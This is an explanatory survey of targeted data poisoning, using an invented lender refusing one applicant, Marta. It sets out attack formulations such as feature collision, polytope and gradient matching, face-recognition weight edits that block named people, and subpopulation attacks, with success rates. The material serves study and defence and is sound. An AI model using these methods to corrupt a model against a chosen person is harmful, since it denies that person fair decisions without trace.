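# Data poisoning that changes one person's outcome, and how to check for it

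## What it means to poison one person's outcome

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. The attacker adds or alters some of the examples, the developer trains a model on them in good faith, and the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both degraded the whole system. Later researchers also studied attacks that change the answer for one chosen input and leave the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. When that input is a person's file, the person gets a wrong outcome from a model that seems to work well.

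### An invented lender

In an invented example, a lender wants to use a model to decide loan applications. It has records of 60,000 past loans. Each record pairs an input (the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments and so on) with a label, which is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if the borrower defaulted. The lender sets aside 10,000 records and uses the other 50,000, called training records, to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. This is supervised learning, which means learning from examples labeled with the right answer.

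The simplest classifier multiplies each of the borrower's numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and approves the loan if the total, called the score, is zero or more. A loss function measures how poorly a score fits the record's label. A common one is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *ys*) for a record with label *y* and score *s*. For a borrower who repaid, the loss is 0 at a score of 2, 0.7 at a score of 0.3, and 2 at a score of −1. The training program adjusts the weights to make the total loss over all 50,000 records as small as it can. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function, but its weights are chosen in the same way.

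This procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, so a false "defaulted" changes the weights just as a true one would. A cruder model shows how few false labels are needed to change one person's outcome. Suppose the lender grouped borrowers with similar files and approved an applicant whenever at least 70% of the group had repaid. In one group of 60 past borrowers, 48 repaid, a rate of 80%. If an attacker changes seven of those 48 labels to "defaulted", the rate drops to 41 in 60, about 68%, and the lender refuses the next applicant in that group. Those seven records are 0.014% of the training data but 12% of the records used to judge that applicant.

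The 10,000 records that the lender set aside form the test set. They were not used to train the model, and the lender knows how those loans ended, so it can compare the model's predictions with the actual outcomes. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so 9,200 correct predictions out of 10,000 give an accuracy of 92%. Because accuracy is an aggregate metric, meaning a score averaged over many cases, it estimates how often the model will err on new applicants but not which applicants it will get wrong.

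The lender will now use the model on one million applicants, including Marta. She would repay a loan, and a model trained on the original records would approve her. But someone altered 50 of the 50,000 training records (0.1%) before training began, and the resulting model refuses her. Marta is the target. The attacker's poison budget, the number of records the attacker could alter, is 50. Marta's own file is not among the 60,000 past loans.

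Credit models refuse some people who would have repaid, even when nobody has tampered with their training data, so a wrong refusal does not prove poisoning. Marta's case is one of tampering because the same training procedure, run on the unaltered records, would have produced a model that approved her. Where training involves chance, such as random starting weights, the comparison is between the shares of training runs that approve her with and without the alterations. The lender cannot directly see that the refusal was wrong or that tampering caused it. Marta never gets the loan, so she has no chance to show that she would have repaid it, and the lender does not know which records to restore.

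### Four aims

Other attackers with the same access to the training data have different aims from Marta's attacker, and a defence against one aim may do nothing against another.

| Aim | Name in the NIST taxonomy | At the lender | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy for everyone | Availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Wrong decisions across the whole pool of applicants | Training data, often a large share |
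| Change one case | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | A refusal for Marta | Training data |
| Change a subgroup | Subpopulation poisoning, a branch of targeted poisoning | Refusals for self-employed applicants in one town | Training data, in proportion to the size of the group |
| Plant a trigger | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023, or NISTAML.021 with correct labels) | Approval for any file with a certain odd value in one field | Training data and the input at the time of decision |

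The 2008 attack on spam filters had the first aim. Researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from it began to block legitimate mail too. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect such attacks by watching the standard metrics, because these fall a long way, but they call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

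The line between one case and a subgroup is less sharp than it looks in the table. In the crude model, the seven false labels would cause refusals for Marta and everyone else whose file falls into her group. To confine the change to her, an attacker must either have a model flexible enough to treat close neighbours differently or choose the poisoned records more carefully.

A backdoor is a hidden rule in the model that changes the output when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present in the input. The attacker normally has to put the trigger into the input as well as into the training data. If the attacker cannot edit Marta's application, a backdoor can change her outcome only if the trigger is something her file already contains, such as her name.

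*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides the field slightly differently. It uses "indiscriminate" for attacks on everyone and keeps the terms "targeted" and "backdoor". It also distinguishes attackers who want a particular wrong answer from those who want any wrong answer, a distinction that disappears when the only possible answers are yes and no. The 2025 edition is still NIST's current final text. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks against agentic systems (AI that acts on its own towards a goal). NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

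### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning takes place before the model is finished, while evasion, the other well-known way to get a wrong answer, takes place afterwards. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input, for instance by changing a few figures in an application so that a bad risk scores well. This requires access to the input, which the attacker often lacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants an organisation's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can send mail to people inside the organisation and so contribute to the data from which the filter learns. Evasion is also difficult at a face-recognition gate with a guard beside it, since the guard would notice if someone tampered with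 a visitor's appearance.

The type of attack determines where someone examining Marta's refusal should look for evidence. An evasion attack leaves altered evidence in the applicant's file, but after a poisoning attack every field in the file can be correct, so checking it may reveal nothing wrong.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do. A defence that works under one threat model can fail under another, so it helps to answer four questions before judging any claim about safety.

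The most limited attacker can change only labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) assume this kind of attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, on the grounds that label errors are common, especially in labels from outside sources, and that features are harder to contaminate. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes inputs, and every altered record still carries a label that a human checker would accept. A checker judges a photograph's label by eye, but a checker with the payment ledger can look up whether a loan was repaid or defaulted. A more powerful attacker changes the model's weights directly, which is called model poisoning, or changes the code that trains the model.

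An attacker's options depend on how the lender gets its model, and Cinà and colleagues describe three arrangements. The lender may train a model from scratch on data it gathered elsewhere. It may download a model someone else trained and adapt it, which is called fine-tuning. Or it may give its data to an outside firm and receive a finished model. A dishonest firm can then alter anything, and the lender's main protection is to measure the model's accuracy on records it kept back. Marta's lender trains its own model, and the 50 altered records may have false labels, false inputs or both.

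Assuming that the attacker can alter 0.1% of the training data is in line with the research. Shafahi and colleagues used less than that in their work on images, while an earlier targeted attack needed the poison to fill at least 12.5% of every batch of records that the training program processed.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the model. This is rare in practice, but it is the worst case a defender can plan for. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker may, for example, know which features the model uses and have data that resemble the lender's. Vassilev and colleagues single out finance as a field where knowing the features matters. An attacker with partial knowledge can train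 a stand-in model, design the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the real one.

The attacker also has to know the target's file. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attack designed for specific test cases is not expected to work on others, so someone who wants Marta refused needs her file or a good guess at it. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves the applicant's own loan. This attacker knows the file exactly because the applicant filled it in.

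The attacker cannot alter Marta's own file, which rules out evasion and any backdoor whose trigger someone would have to add to her application.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it takes some control over training. The incidents they list are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass mailings meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and none of the attacks targeted a single person. In the laboratory, researchers had tested nearly all the clean-label targeted attacks in the 2025 taxonomy only on images, and the one exception needed control of a large share of the training set. Attacks that flip labels to harm a subgroup do work on tabular data, the kind a lender keeps. The evidence therefore supports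 Marta's case well if the 50 records have false labels, but the case is more of an extrapolation if all their labels are correct.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

Marta's refusal comes from the trained model, and the lender, not the attacker, sets that model's weights through ordinary training. For any candidate set of altered records, the attacker therefore has to work out which model the lender's training would produce and what that model would output for Marta. The best poison is the candidate that brings the output closest to a firm refusal. This is called a bilevel, or two-level, problem because the lender's optimisation problem sits inside the attacker's. Cinà and colleagues use it as a common framework for poisoning attacks.

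Let $D$ be the clean training set and $k$ the poison budget, and let $A_k(D)$ contain every training set of the same size that differs from $D$ in at most $k$ records. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $s_\theta(x)$ for the score that a model with those weights gives to input $x$, and $\ell$ for the loss. Marta's file is $x_t$, and the label the attacker wants for her is $y_t = -1$. The attacker then solves

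$$\min_{D' \in A_k(D)} \ \ell\big(s_{\theta^*(D')}(x_t),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D') \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \ell\big(s_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

The condition on the right is the lender's training on the poisoned set $D'$, which yields the weights $\theta^*(D')$. The expression on the left is the attacker's choice among the sets the budget allows. The attack succeeds if Marta's score $s_{\theta^*(D')}(x_t)$ falls below zero. For the applicant who wants an undeserved approval, $y_t$ is +1 and the rest stays the same.

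The attacker aims to change only Marta's outcome. Harming other applicants gains the attacker nothing, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden can add a term to the objective that penalises any loss of accuracy for other applicants.

An attacker cannot solve this problem by trying every possibility. Even an attacker who can only flip labels has about $10^{170}$ ways to pick 50 records out of 50,000, and would have to train a model to check each one. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as feature collision, which makes a poison record resemble the target in the model's internal representation, and gradient matching, which makes the poison push the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

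The lender can ask whether any $D'$ in $A_k(D)$ changes Marta's answer. A proof that none does is a pointwise certificate for her at budget $k$. The smallest $k at which some $D'$ does change it is a measure of her exposure. Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on a closely related number, the minimum number of label changes needed to change a prediction.

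## How correctly labelled training data can change one prediction

The simplest way to change one prediction is to add falsely labelled training examples that closely resemble the target. Suppose the lender scored every borrower from 0 to 10 for income and for debts, and decided each application by the majority label among the three past borrowers with the most similar scores. Marta scores 6 for income and 4 for debts, and the lender has records of six past borrowers.

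| Past borrower | Income | Debts | True label | Distance from Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | Repaid | 1.0 |
| B | 7 | 4 | Repaid | 1.0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | Repaid | 1.4 |
| D | 8 | 3 | Repaid | 2.2 |
| E | 4 | 6 | Defaulted | 2.8 |
| F | 3 | 7 | Defaulted | 4.2 |

A, B and C are nearest to Marta and all three repaid, so the lender approves her. If an attacker changes the labels of A and B to "defaulted", two of the three votes go against her and the lender refuses her. An applicant with an income of 8 and debts of 2 still gets a loan, because the nearest three are D, B and C, and only B's label is false. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 6 both before and after the attack. On a plot of incomes and debts, the decision boundary (the line between approvals and refusals) ran between Marta and E before the attack, but now it bulges out to put Marta on the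 refusal side. With 50,000 borrowers, the bulge could be much smaller.

A weighted-sum classifier has a straight boundary, so an attacker who moves it past Marta also moves it past everyone between its old and new positions. If the target is already near the boundary, the attacker may still need very few false labels. In one case from Gupta and colleagues, changing the labels of two of 1,404 handwritten digits made a linear classifier classify a particular "0" as a "4". Across all the test digits, their average upper bound on the number of labels needed was about 1% of the training data. For a set of loan records it was 31%, although that count includes every label a straight boundary would get wrong anyway.

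The attacker could also add a copy of Marta's own file with the label "defaulted". A checker who compared labels with the payment ledger would catch this and the changes to A and B. Clean-label attacks are designed to pass such a check. With photographs, the attacker changes a picture's effect on the model without changing what a person sees in it.

This attack takes more ingenuity with photographs than with loan files, which may be easier to alter unnoticed because nobody can tell from a borrower's income and debts whether the loan was repaid. An attacker could change the recorded figures of people who really did default so that they resemble Marta's. Every label would still match the ledger, but the altered records would have the same effect on her prediction as the false labels on A and B. To find the altered records, the lender would have to check the inputs, for instance against payslips.

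### Feature collision

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, much like the lender's simplest classifier. Those numbers are the network's internal representation of the picture. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have almost the same representation, in which case the last layer can barely distinguish them.

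In the feature-collision attack of 2018, Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $b$, an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. If the aim is to pass off a photograph of a dog as a fish, the base image shows a fish. Let $f(x)$ be the representation of picture $x$, and let $x_t$ be the target. The poison $p$ is the picture that minimises a sum of two terms:

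$$p = \arg\min_x \ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the network's representations of the poison and the target, so it is small when the network represents the two images similarly. The second term measures how much the poison's pixels differ from those of the base image. When this difference is small, the poison still looks like a fish, and a person will label it "fish". The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

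This formula avoids the two-level problem by leaving out the victim's training (the victim is whoever trains on the poisoned data). If the poison $p$ and the dog image $x_t$ had identical representations, any last layer would classify them the same way, so one that learned to classify the poison as a fish would also classify the dog as a fish.

The formula does not ensure that the labels are clean. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, point out that its second term only discourages large changes to the picture. They prefer a fixed limit on how much any pixel may change.

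Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on a network that others had trained on a large collection of photographs. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they retrained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poison. They did this 1,099 times, with a different target each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other pictures was 99.5% before the attack and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most. The decision boundary in the last layer turned by an average of 23 degrees.

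The attack's 100% success rate is partly due to the small size of the task. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible. If a lender fits a few dozen weights to 50,000 records, a single odd record can affect the model far less.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, a single poison failed. The early layers changed until the poison's representation was back among those of other pictures in its class, while the target's stayed where it was. To keep the two from separating, they made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. Retraining then tended to move the target's representation along with the poisons', and about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog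 succeeded.

These tests used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Fifty poisons are therefore 0.1% of the data, the same share that Marta's attacker controls. But the network was small, and it started from weights it had already learned on clean data.

For feature collision, the attacker must know the network and its weights but doesn't need to know the victim's other training data. Assuming this knowledge is realistic when the victim builds on a network that anyone can download.

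### Surrounding the target

Different networks can represent the same example differently, so a poison whose representation is close to the target's in the attacker's network may be far from it in the victim's. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked for an attack that would work despite this difference. Their attacker cannot see the victim's network and uses substitute networks trained on similar data.

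Feature collision works poorly on several stand-in networks at once. Each poison has to match the target in hundreds or thousands of numbers per network, and traces of the target begin to show. In one example, a fish's tail became visible in a picture of a hook. Placing poisons close to the target also does not always change its prediction. Zhu and colleagues draw a two-dimensional case in which two poisons are the nearest training points to the target, yet the best straight boundary still separates them from it.

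They therefore place the poisons around the target. Suppose the target's representation is a weighted average of the representations of $k$ poisons:

$$f(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1 .$$

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, because the last layer computes a weighted sum. For example, if three poisons score −0.2, −0.9 and −0.4 and the target is at their centre, it scores −0.5. Any last layer that gives all the poisons a negative score therefore also gives the target a negative score. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, some last layer can give every poison the label the attacker wants and still classify the target correctly. The enclosed region is a convex polytope, which gives the attack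 its name.

In an unfamiliar network, the representations will not be exactly where the attacker expected. The polytope attack leaves more room for this error because the target can land anywhere inside the enclosed region or close to it, while feature collision needs the target to land close to a single point. Zhu and colleagues put five poisons among 500 pictures (1%) and retrained only the last layer. The polytope attack succeeded in about half or more of attempts against most of the eight networks they tried, including some with an architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers) that the attacker had not used. Feature collision's success rate never exceeded 50%.

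The polytope attack has a weakness at the edge of the region. Once the target is just inside, the objective gives no reason to move it further in, and a small difference between networks can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix all the weights $c_j$ at $1/k$, which pulls the target towards the centre. With $m$ stand-in networks, whose representations are $f_1$ to $f_m$, the attacker minimises

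$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| f_i(x_t) - \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j) \big\|^2}{\| f_i(x_t) \|^2}$$

while keeping every poison within a fixed distance of its base image. Dividing by the size of the target's representation stops a network that happens to produce large numbers from dominating the sum.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether centring was what helped by comparing equal weights with nine unequal sets. The attack generally succeeded more often as the weights became more equal, especially against unfamiliar architectures. When the victim retrained all the layers of a pretrained network, the best version of the bullseye attack succeeded 26.75 percentage points more often than the original polytope attack.

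Both attacks depend on the attacker having data similar to the victim's. In most of these experiments, the stand-in networks were trained on the same pictures as the victim's network. When Aghakhani and colleagues removed the overlap completely, the success rate fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped.

They also studied a target whose appearance varies. A car looks different from each angle, much as Marta's file will change if she pays off a credit card before she applies. Aiming the poisons at the average representation of five photographs of a car, instead of at one photograph, raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%. The attacker still needed only five poisons.

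### Gradient matching

Feature collision and the polytope attacks both use a representation that exists before the victim trains on the poison. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and forms its representation during training, so the poison's position in an earlier network's representation may have little effect.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets the training steps instead. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the network, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

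The attacker cares about the loss on the target with the wrong label $y_t$. The victim never calculates its gradient, because the target is not in the training data. The victim does calculate gradients for the poisons $p_j$ with their correct labels $y_j$. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's problem, the two gradients are

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(s_\theta(x_t), y_t\big), \qquad g_p = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(s_\theta(p_j), y_j\big),$$

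and the attacker makes small, limited changes to the poisons so as to minimise

$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|} .$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which depends only on their directions. $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the lengths of gradients vary greatly during training.

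A short calculation shows why direction matters. If the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against its training gradient $g$, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\langle g_t, g \rangle .$$

This number is negative whenever $g$ and $g_t$ point in broadly the same direction. The victim's step then makes the attacker's preferred answer more likely, even though the victim is only fitting correctly labelled data. The argument covers the weights of every layer, so it does not assume that the representation is fixed.

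Geiping and colleagues prove that gradient descent will drive the network towards the attacker's error if the step sizes are suitable and the alignment holds at nearly every step. The attacker cannot ensure this, and instead matches the gradients at only one set of weights, taken from an already trained network. Experiments are needed to show whether the alignment carries over to the victim's training. In a test on ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it turned negative, so ordinary training was moving the network away from the attacker's error.

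For the lender's weighted-sum classifier with the hinge loss, ignoring the constant in the score, the gradient for a record with input $x$ and label $y$ is $-yx$ whenever the loss is above zero. The gradient for Marta with the label −1 is therefore her file, $x_t$, and the gradient for a poison that really did default is its own file, $p_j$. The gradients match when the sum of the poisons' files is proportional to Marta's file. In a linear model, then, correctly labelled defaulters have to resemble Marta as a group in their plain figures, although no single one has to. In a neural network, this resemblance can be hidden.

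The attacker needs a trained network with the same architecture as the victim, but doesn't need to know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which it processes the data. The attacker also needs the records to be altered, but not the rest of the training set. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1%, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the same set-up, the bullseye objective succeeded in 3.75% of attempts and the feature-collision objective in 1.25%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, gradient matching succeeded in 80% of attempts with a budget of 0.05%.

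### When the victim's model differs

Cinà and colleagues write that, under mild conditions, an attack designed on a stand-in model is very likely to work on the real one. Clean-label attacks have a weaker record in tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested the main attacks under the same rules, with 100 trials each, random targets and a strict limit on changes to the pictures. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

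| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known to the attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

The figures for training from scratch are averages over three architectures, only one of which the attacker knew. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%. In these trials, the attacker knew the architecture.

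Differences between the tests may explain why the benchmark showed a drop from 85% to 8.5% while Zhu and colleagues succeeded against unfamiliar networks. Zhu and colleagues designed each set of poisons on up to 18 stand-in networks and allowed larger changes to the pictures, whereas the benchmark attacker had one network. The number of stand-ins also matters for gradient matching. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues found that poisons made with a single ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against that architecture, 36% against the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% against the less similar VGG11. Poisons made with two networks of each architecture succeeded in 35% of trials against VGG11. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives a lender some protection, but an attacker who can guess a short list of likely designs can remove much of it.

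Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing their design. The attacker's label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five answers in all of them. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu describe an attack that requires knowing only the victim's task and list of labels, and they report success close to 100%. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not include this attack in their comparison, and Guo and Liu argue intuitively, without a proof, that it should transfer.

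Changes made for reasons other than security can also spoil an attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original conditions for feature collision, the attack succeeded in 92% of trials. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, which is routine practice, and to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target picture. An attacker can prepare for some of these changes. In one test, random cropping and flipping cut gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but a version designed for those changes reached 91.25%.

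Some of the early success also came from poisons that a careful checker would have rejected. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a feature-collision poison that was made from a picture of a cat but is no longer recognisable as one. Every attack they tested became less effective under a tighter limit on pixel changes. They also found that when 1% of the training set was poisoned, success varied with the size of the set, with no consistent trend. A percentage from a study of 2,500 pictures is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same percentage in 50,000 loan records.

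These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and are still the standard ones. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its three representative clean-label attacks. The main recent correction comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026). They ran gradient matching against 100 pictures of aeroplanes, trying to move each picture into each of the nine other classes in turn, with a budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, which confirms that the attack is strong, but success varied widely between targets. Their attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training method. For attackers without that knowledge, they cite the drop in success that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured rather than measuring it themselves.

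Xu and colleagues also tried poisoning less of the training data. With 1% poisoned, gradient matching almost always succeeded against pictures of dogs. With 0.1% poisoned, as in Marta's case, it succeeded in 26% to 66% of trials, depending on how consistently models trained on clean data had classified the target. Those rates are for a fully informed attacker working with photographs. An attacker who had to guess the lender's model would probably do worse, unless the lender had built it on a public one.

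## Backdoors keyed to one person, group or name

A backdoor's success depends only on whether its trigger is present, whereas the attacks in the previous section target one input and their success depends on where Marta's whole file lies relative to the poison.

Marta's attacker cannot edit her application, so the trigger has to be something she supplies herself: her face, her name, or a combination of attributes that hardly anyone else shares. With such a trigger, the attacker doesn't need to know her income or debts.

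Suppose the lender's records also include occupation, district and year of birth. If 1 applicant in 200 has Marta's occupation, 1 in 500 lives in her district and 1 in 50 was born in her year, and these attributes are independent, then 1 applicant in 5 million shares all three. Among a million applicants, the expected number of other people with the same combination is 0.2, so a backdoor keyed to it would usually affect only Marta. However, the lender's model would have to be flexible enough to learn the combination. A weighted sum could lower Marta's score only by also lowering the scores of other people, such as those in her district or occupation.

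Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe the choice of victims with a filter function $F$, which equals 1 for inputs the attacker wants to affect and 0 for all others. Let $M$ be the clean model, $\hat M$ the tampered one and $y$ the correct answer. Two numbers then describe the attack:

$$\text{target damage} = \Pr[\hat M(x) \ne y \mid F(x)=1] - \Pr[M(x) \ne y \mid F(x)=1],$$

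$$\text{collateral damage} = \Pr[\hat M(x) \ne y \mid F(x)=0] - \Pr[M(x) \ne y \mid F(x)=0].$$

A hidden attack must cause large target damage and collateral damage close to zero. When the filter $F$ selects a single file, the attack is the targeted poisoning described in the previous section. $F$ can also select every photograph of one person, every text that mentions a name, or every applicant with certain attributes.

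### A face as the trigger

Many face-recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network represents each photograph as a list of numbers (512 in the system discussed here), which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. If the angle between the two arrows is below a threshold, the system declares a match. This also works for people who were not in the training data.

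Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, edited the weights of a face recognition network's last layer so that it failed on people they had chosen. They did not alter the training data or train the network further. They needed only the network and some photographs of each target.

The edit works because photographs of one person produce arrows that point in roughly the same direction. The edited layer removes the part of each arrow that lies along that shared direction, leaving only the part that varies from one photograph to the next. These remainders point in all directions, so the angle between any two of them is usually large and the system classifies the photographs as showing different people. Other people's arrows are nearly at right angles to the target's, because a space with 512 dimensions has room for many such directions. An arrow in a random direction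 loses on average only 1/512 of its squared length, so the angles between other people's photographs hardly change.

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edit on ten celebrities, whom they expected to be hard targets because face datasets contain so many pictures of them. The edited networks failed to match two photographs of the targeted celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases. On pairs of photographs of other people, the original network was 99.35% accurate, and the edited ones were 99.25% to 99.38% accurate. For seven of the ten celebrities, the loss of accuracy was below 0.05 percentage points. When the researchers put all ten edits into one network, accuracy on other people fell by 0.48 percentage points, and each edit still worked at least 96.39% of the time.

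A related edit makes the network mistake two people for each other. With this edit, the network classified photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47% of cases. This second edit was less reliable in general. For randomly chosen pairs of people, it succeeded 94.82% of the time on the standard test, but only 67.52% of the time with a different set of weights and a stricter threshold.

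If Marta's lender checked identity by comparing a selfie with a passport photograph, an edit of the first kind could stop her application before it reached the credit model, even if every training record for both models was genuine. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the edited network to the lender by downloading a public model, editing it, and uploading it again as an improved version. Because developers often retrain only the last layer, a change confined to that layer looks normal. The basic edit leaves a mathematical trace in the weights, but the researchers also describe a version that hides it. For some other backdoors, there are proofs that no efficient test can find them.

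This is direct evidence that someone can change the outcome for one named person, but the attack depends on what the network was built to do. A face-recognition network has to represent each person's identity as a distinct direction, which an attacker can remove, whereas a credit model doesn't need to represent Marta separately from other applicants with similar finances.

### Groups defined by their attributes

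A subpopulation attack works through the training data. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the lender's model nor its training records. The attacker has separate data of the same kind and can add records to the training set, but cannot change existing ones.

They defined subgroups in two ways. One was to match recorded attributes exactly, such as education, race and gender in a census dataset. The other was to run the attacker's data through a neural network and group records with similar internal representations, usually into 100 clusters. Clustering doesn't require recorded attributes, and attacks on clusters generally did more damage. In both cases, the basic attack added mislabeled records typical of the subgroup to the training set, so it is not a clean-label attack.

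In CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in many of the earlier experiments, adding 126 records to a training set of 25,000 pictures (about 0.5%) produced an error of 74% on one cluster. The paper's tables give such figures as increases over the clean model's error, so the final error rate may have been higher.

The researchers also attacked a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Adding 12 records to a training set of 7,000 cut accuracy from 100% to 60% for people over 60 whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern. For white people aged 30 to 45, accuracy fell by only 15.2 points. The drop in the most affected subgroup was exactly 40 points at all three poison levels they tried, probably because the subgroup contained few test pictures, which would make the figure rough.

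The census data most resemble a lender's. The model uses a table of personal attributes to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An attack on Black women whose education ended with high school lowered the model's accuracy on that group from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the most affected cluster, which had about 50 members, roughly 100 added records raised the error rate by 66.7 percentage points.

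The next table shows what happened outside the subgroups. The attacker added as many records as the cluster had members in the attacker's own data. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the five most affected clusters.

| Data | Model | Rise in error inside the cluster | Rise in error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Small | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Large | 61.6 | 1.3 |
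| Census records | Small | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Faces | Small | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces | Large | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews | Small | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews | Large | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Poisoning did more damage inside the clusters when the model was larger, perhaps because larger models learn separate rules for small groups. It did little damage outside the clusters, though much more than the face-recognition edits did. Clusters rarely have sharp boundaries, and the model also makes errors on some people outside a cluster who resemble its members.

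These figures are for the clusters where the attack worked best, which the researchers identified afterwards. Other clusters were much more resistant, and none fell to zero accuracy. An attacker who doesn't care which group is harmed can choose the most vulnerable one, but Marta's attacker has to target the group she belongs to. The figures are also group averages, so even if the error rate in Marta's cluster rises by 34 points, her own answer might not change.

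Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defences. Suppose a learning algorithm sorts $n$ training records into $k$ groups and decides each group's answer only from that group's records. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ records. An attacker who adds that many records with the opposite label can make it impossible for the algorithm to distinguish them from the genuine ones, and it will keep its original answer less than half the time. If the lender's 50,000 records fell into 1,000 groups, 50 added records would be enough to attack the smallest group this way.

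The theorem covers methods such as nearest-neighbour voting, and there is only partial evidence that neural networks behave the same way. The theorem also assumes that no person intervenes. Someone with a carefully labelled set of records from the affected group could notice the attack, but would need to know which group to check.

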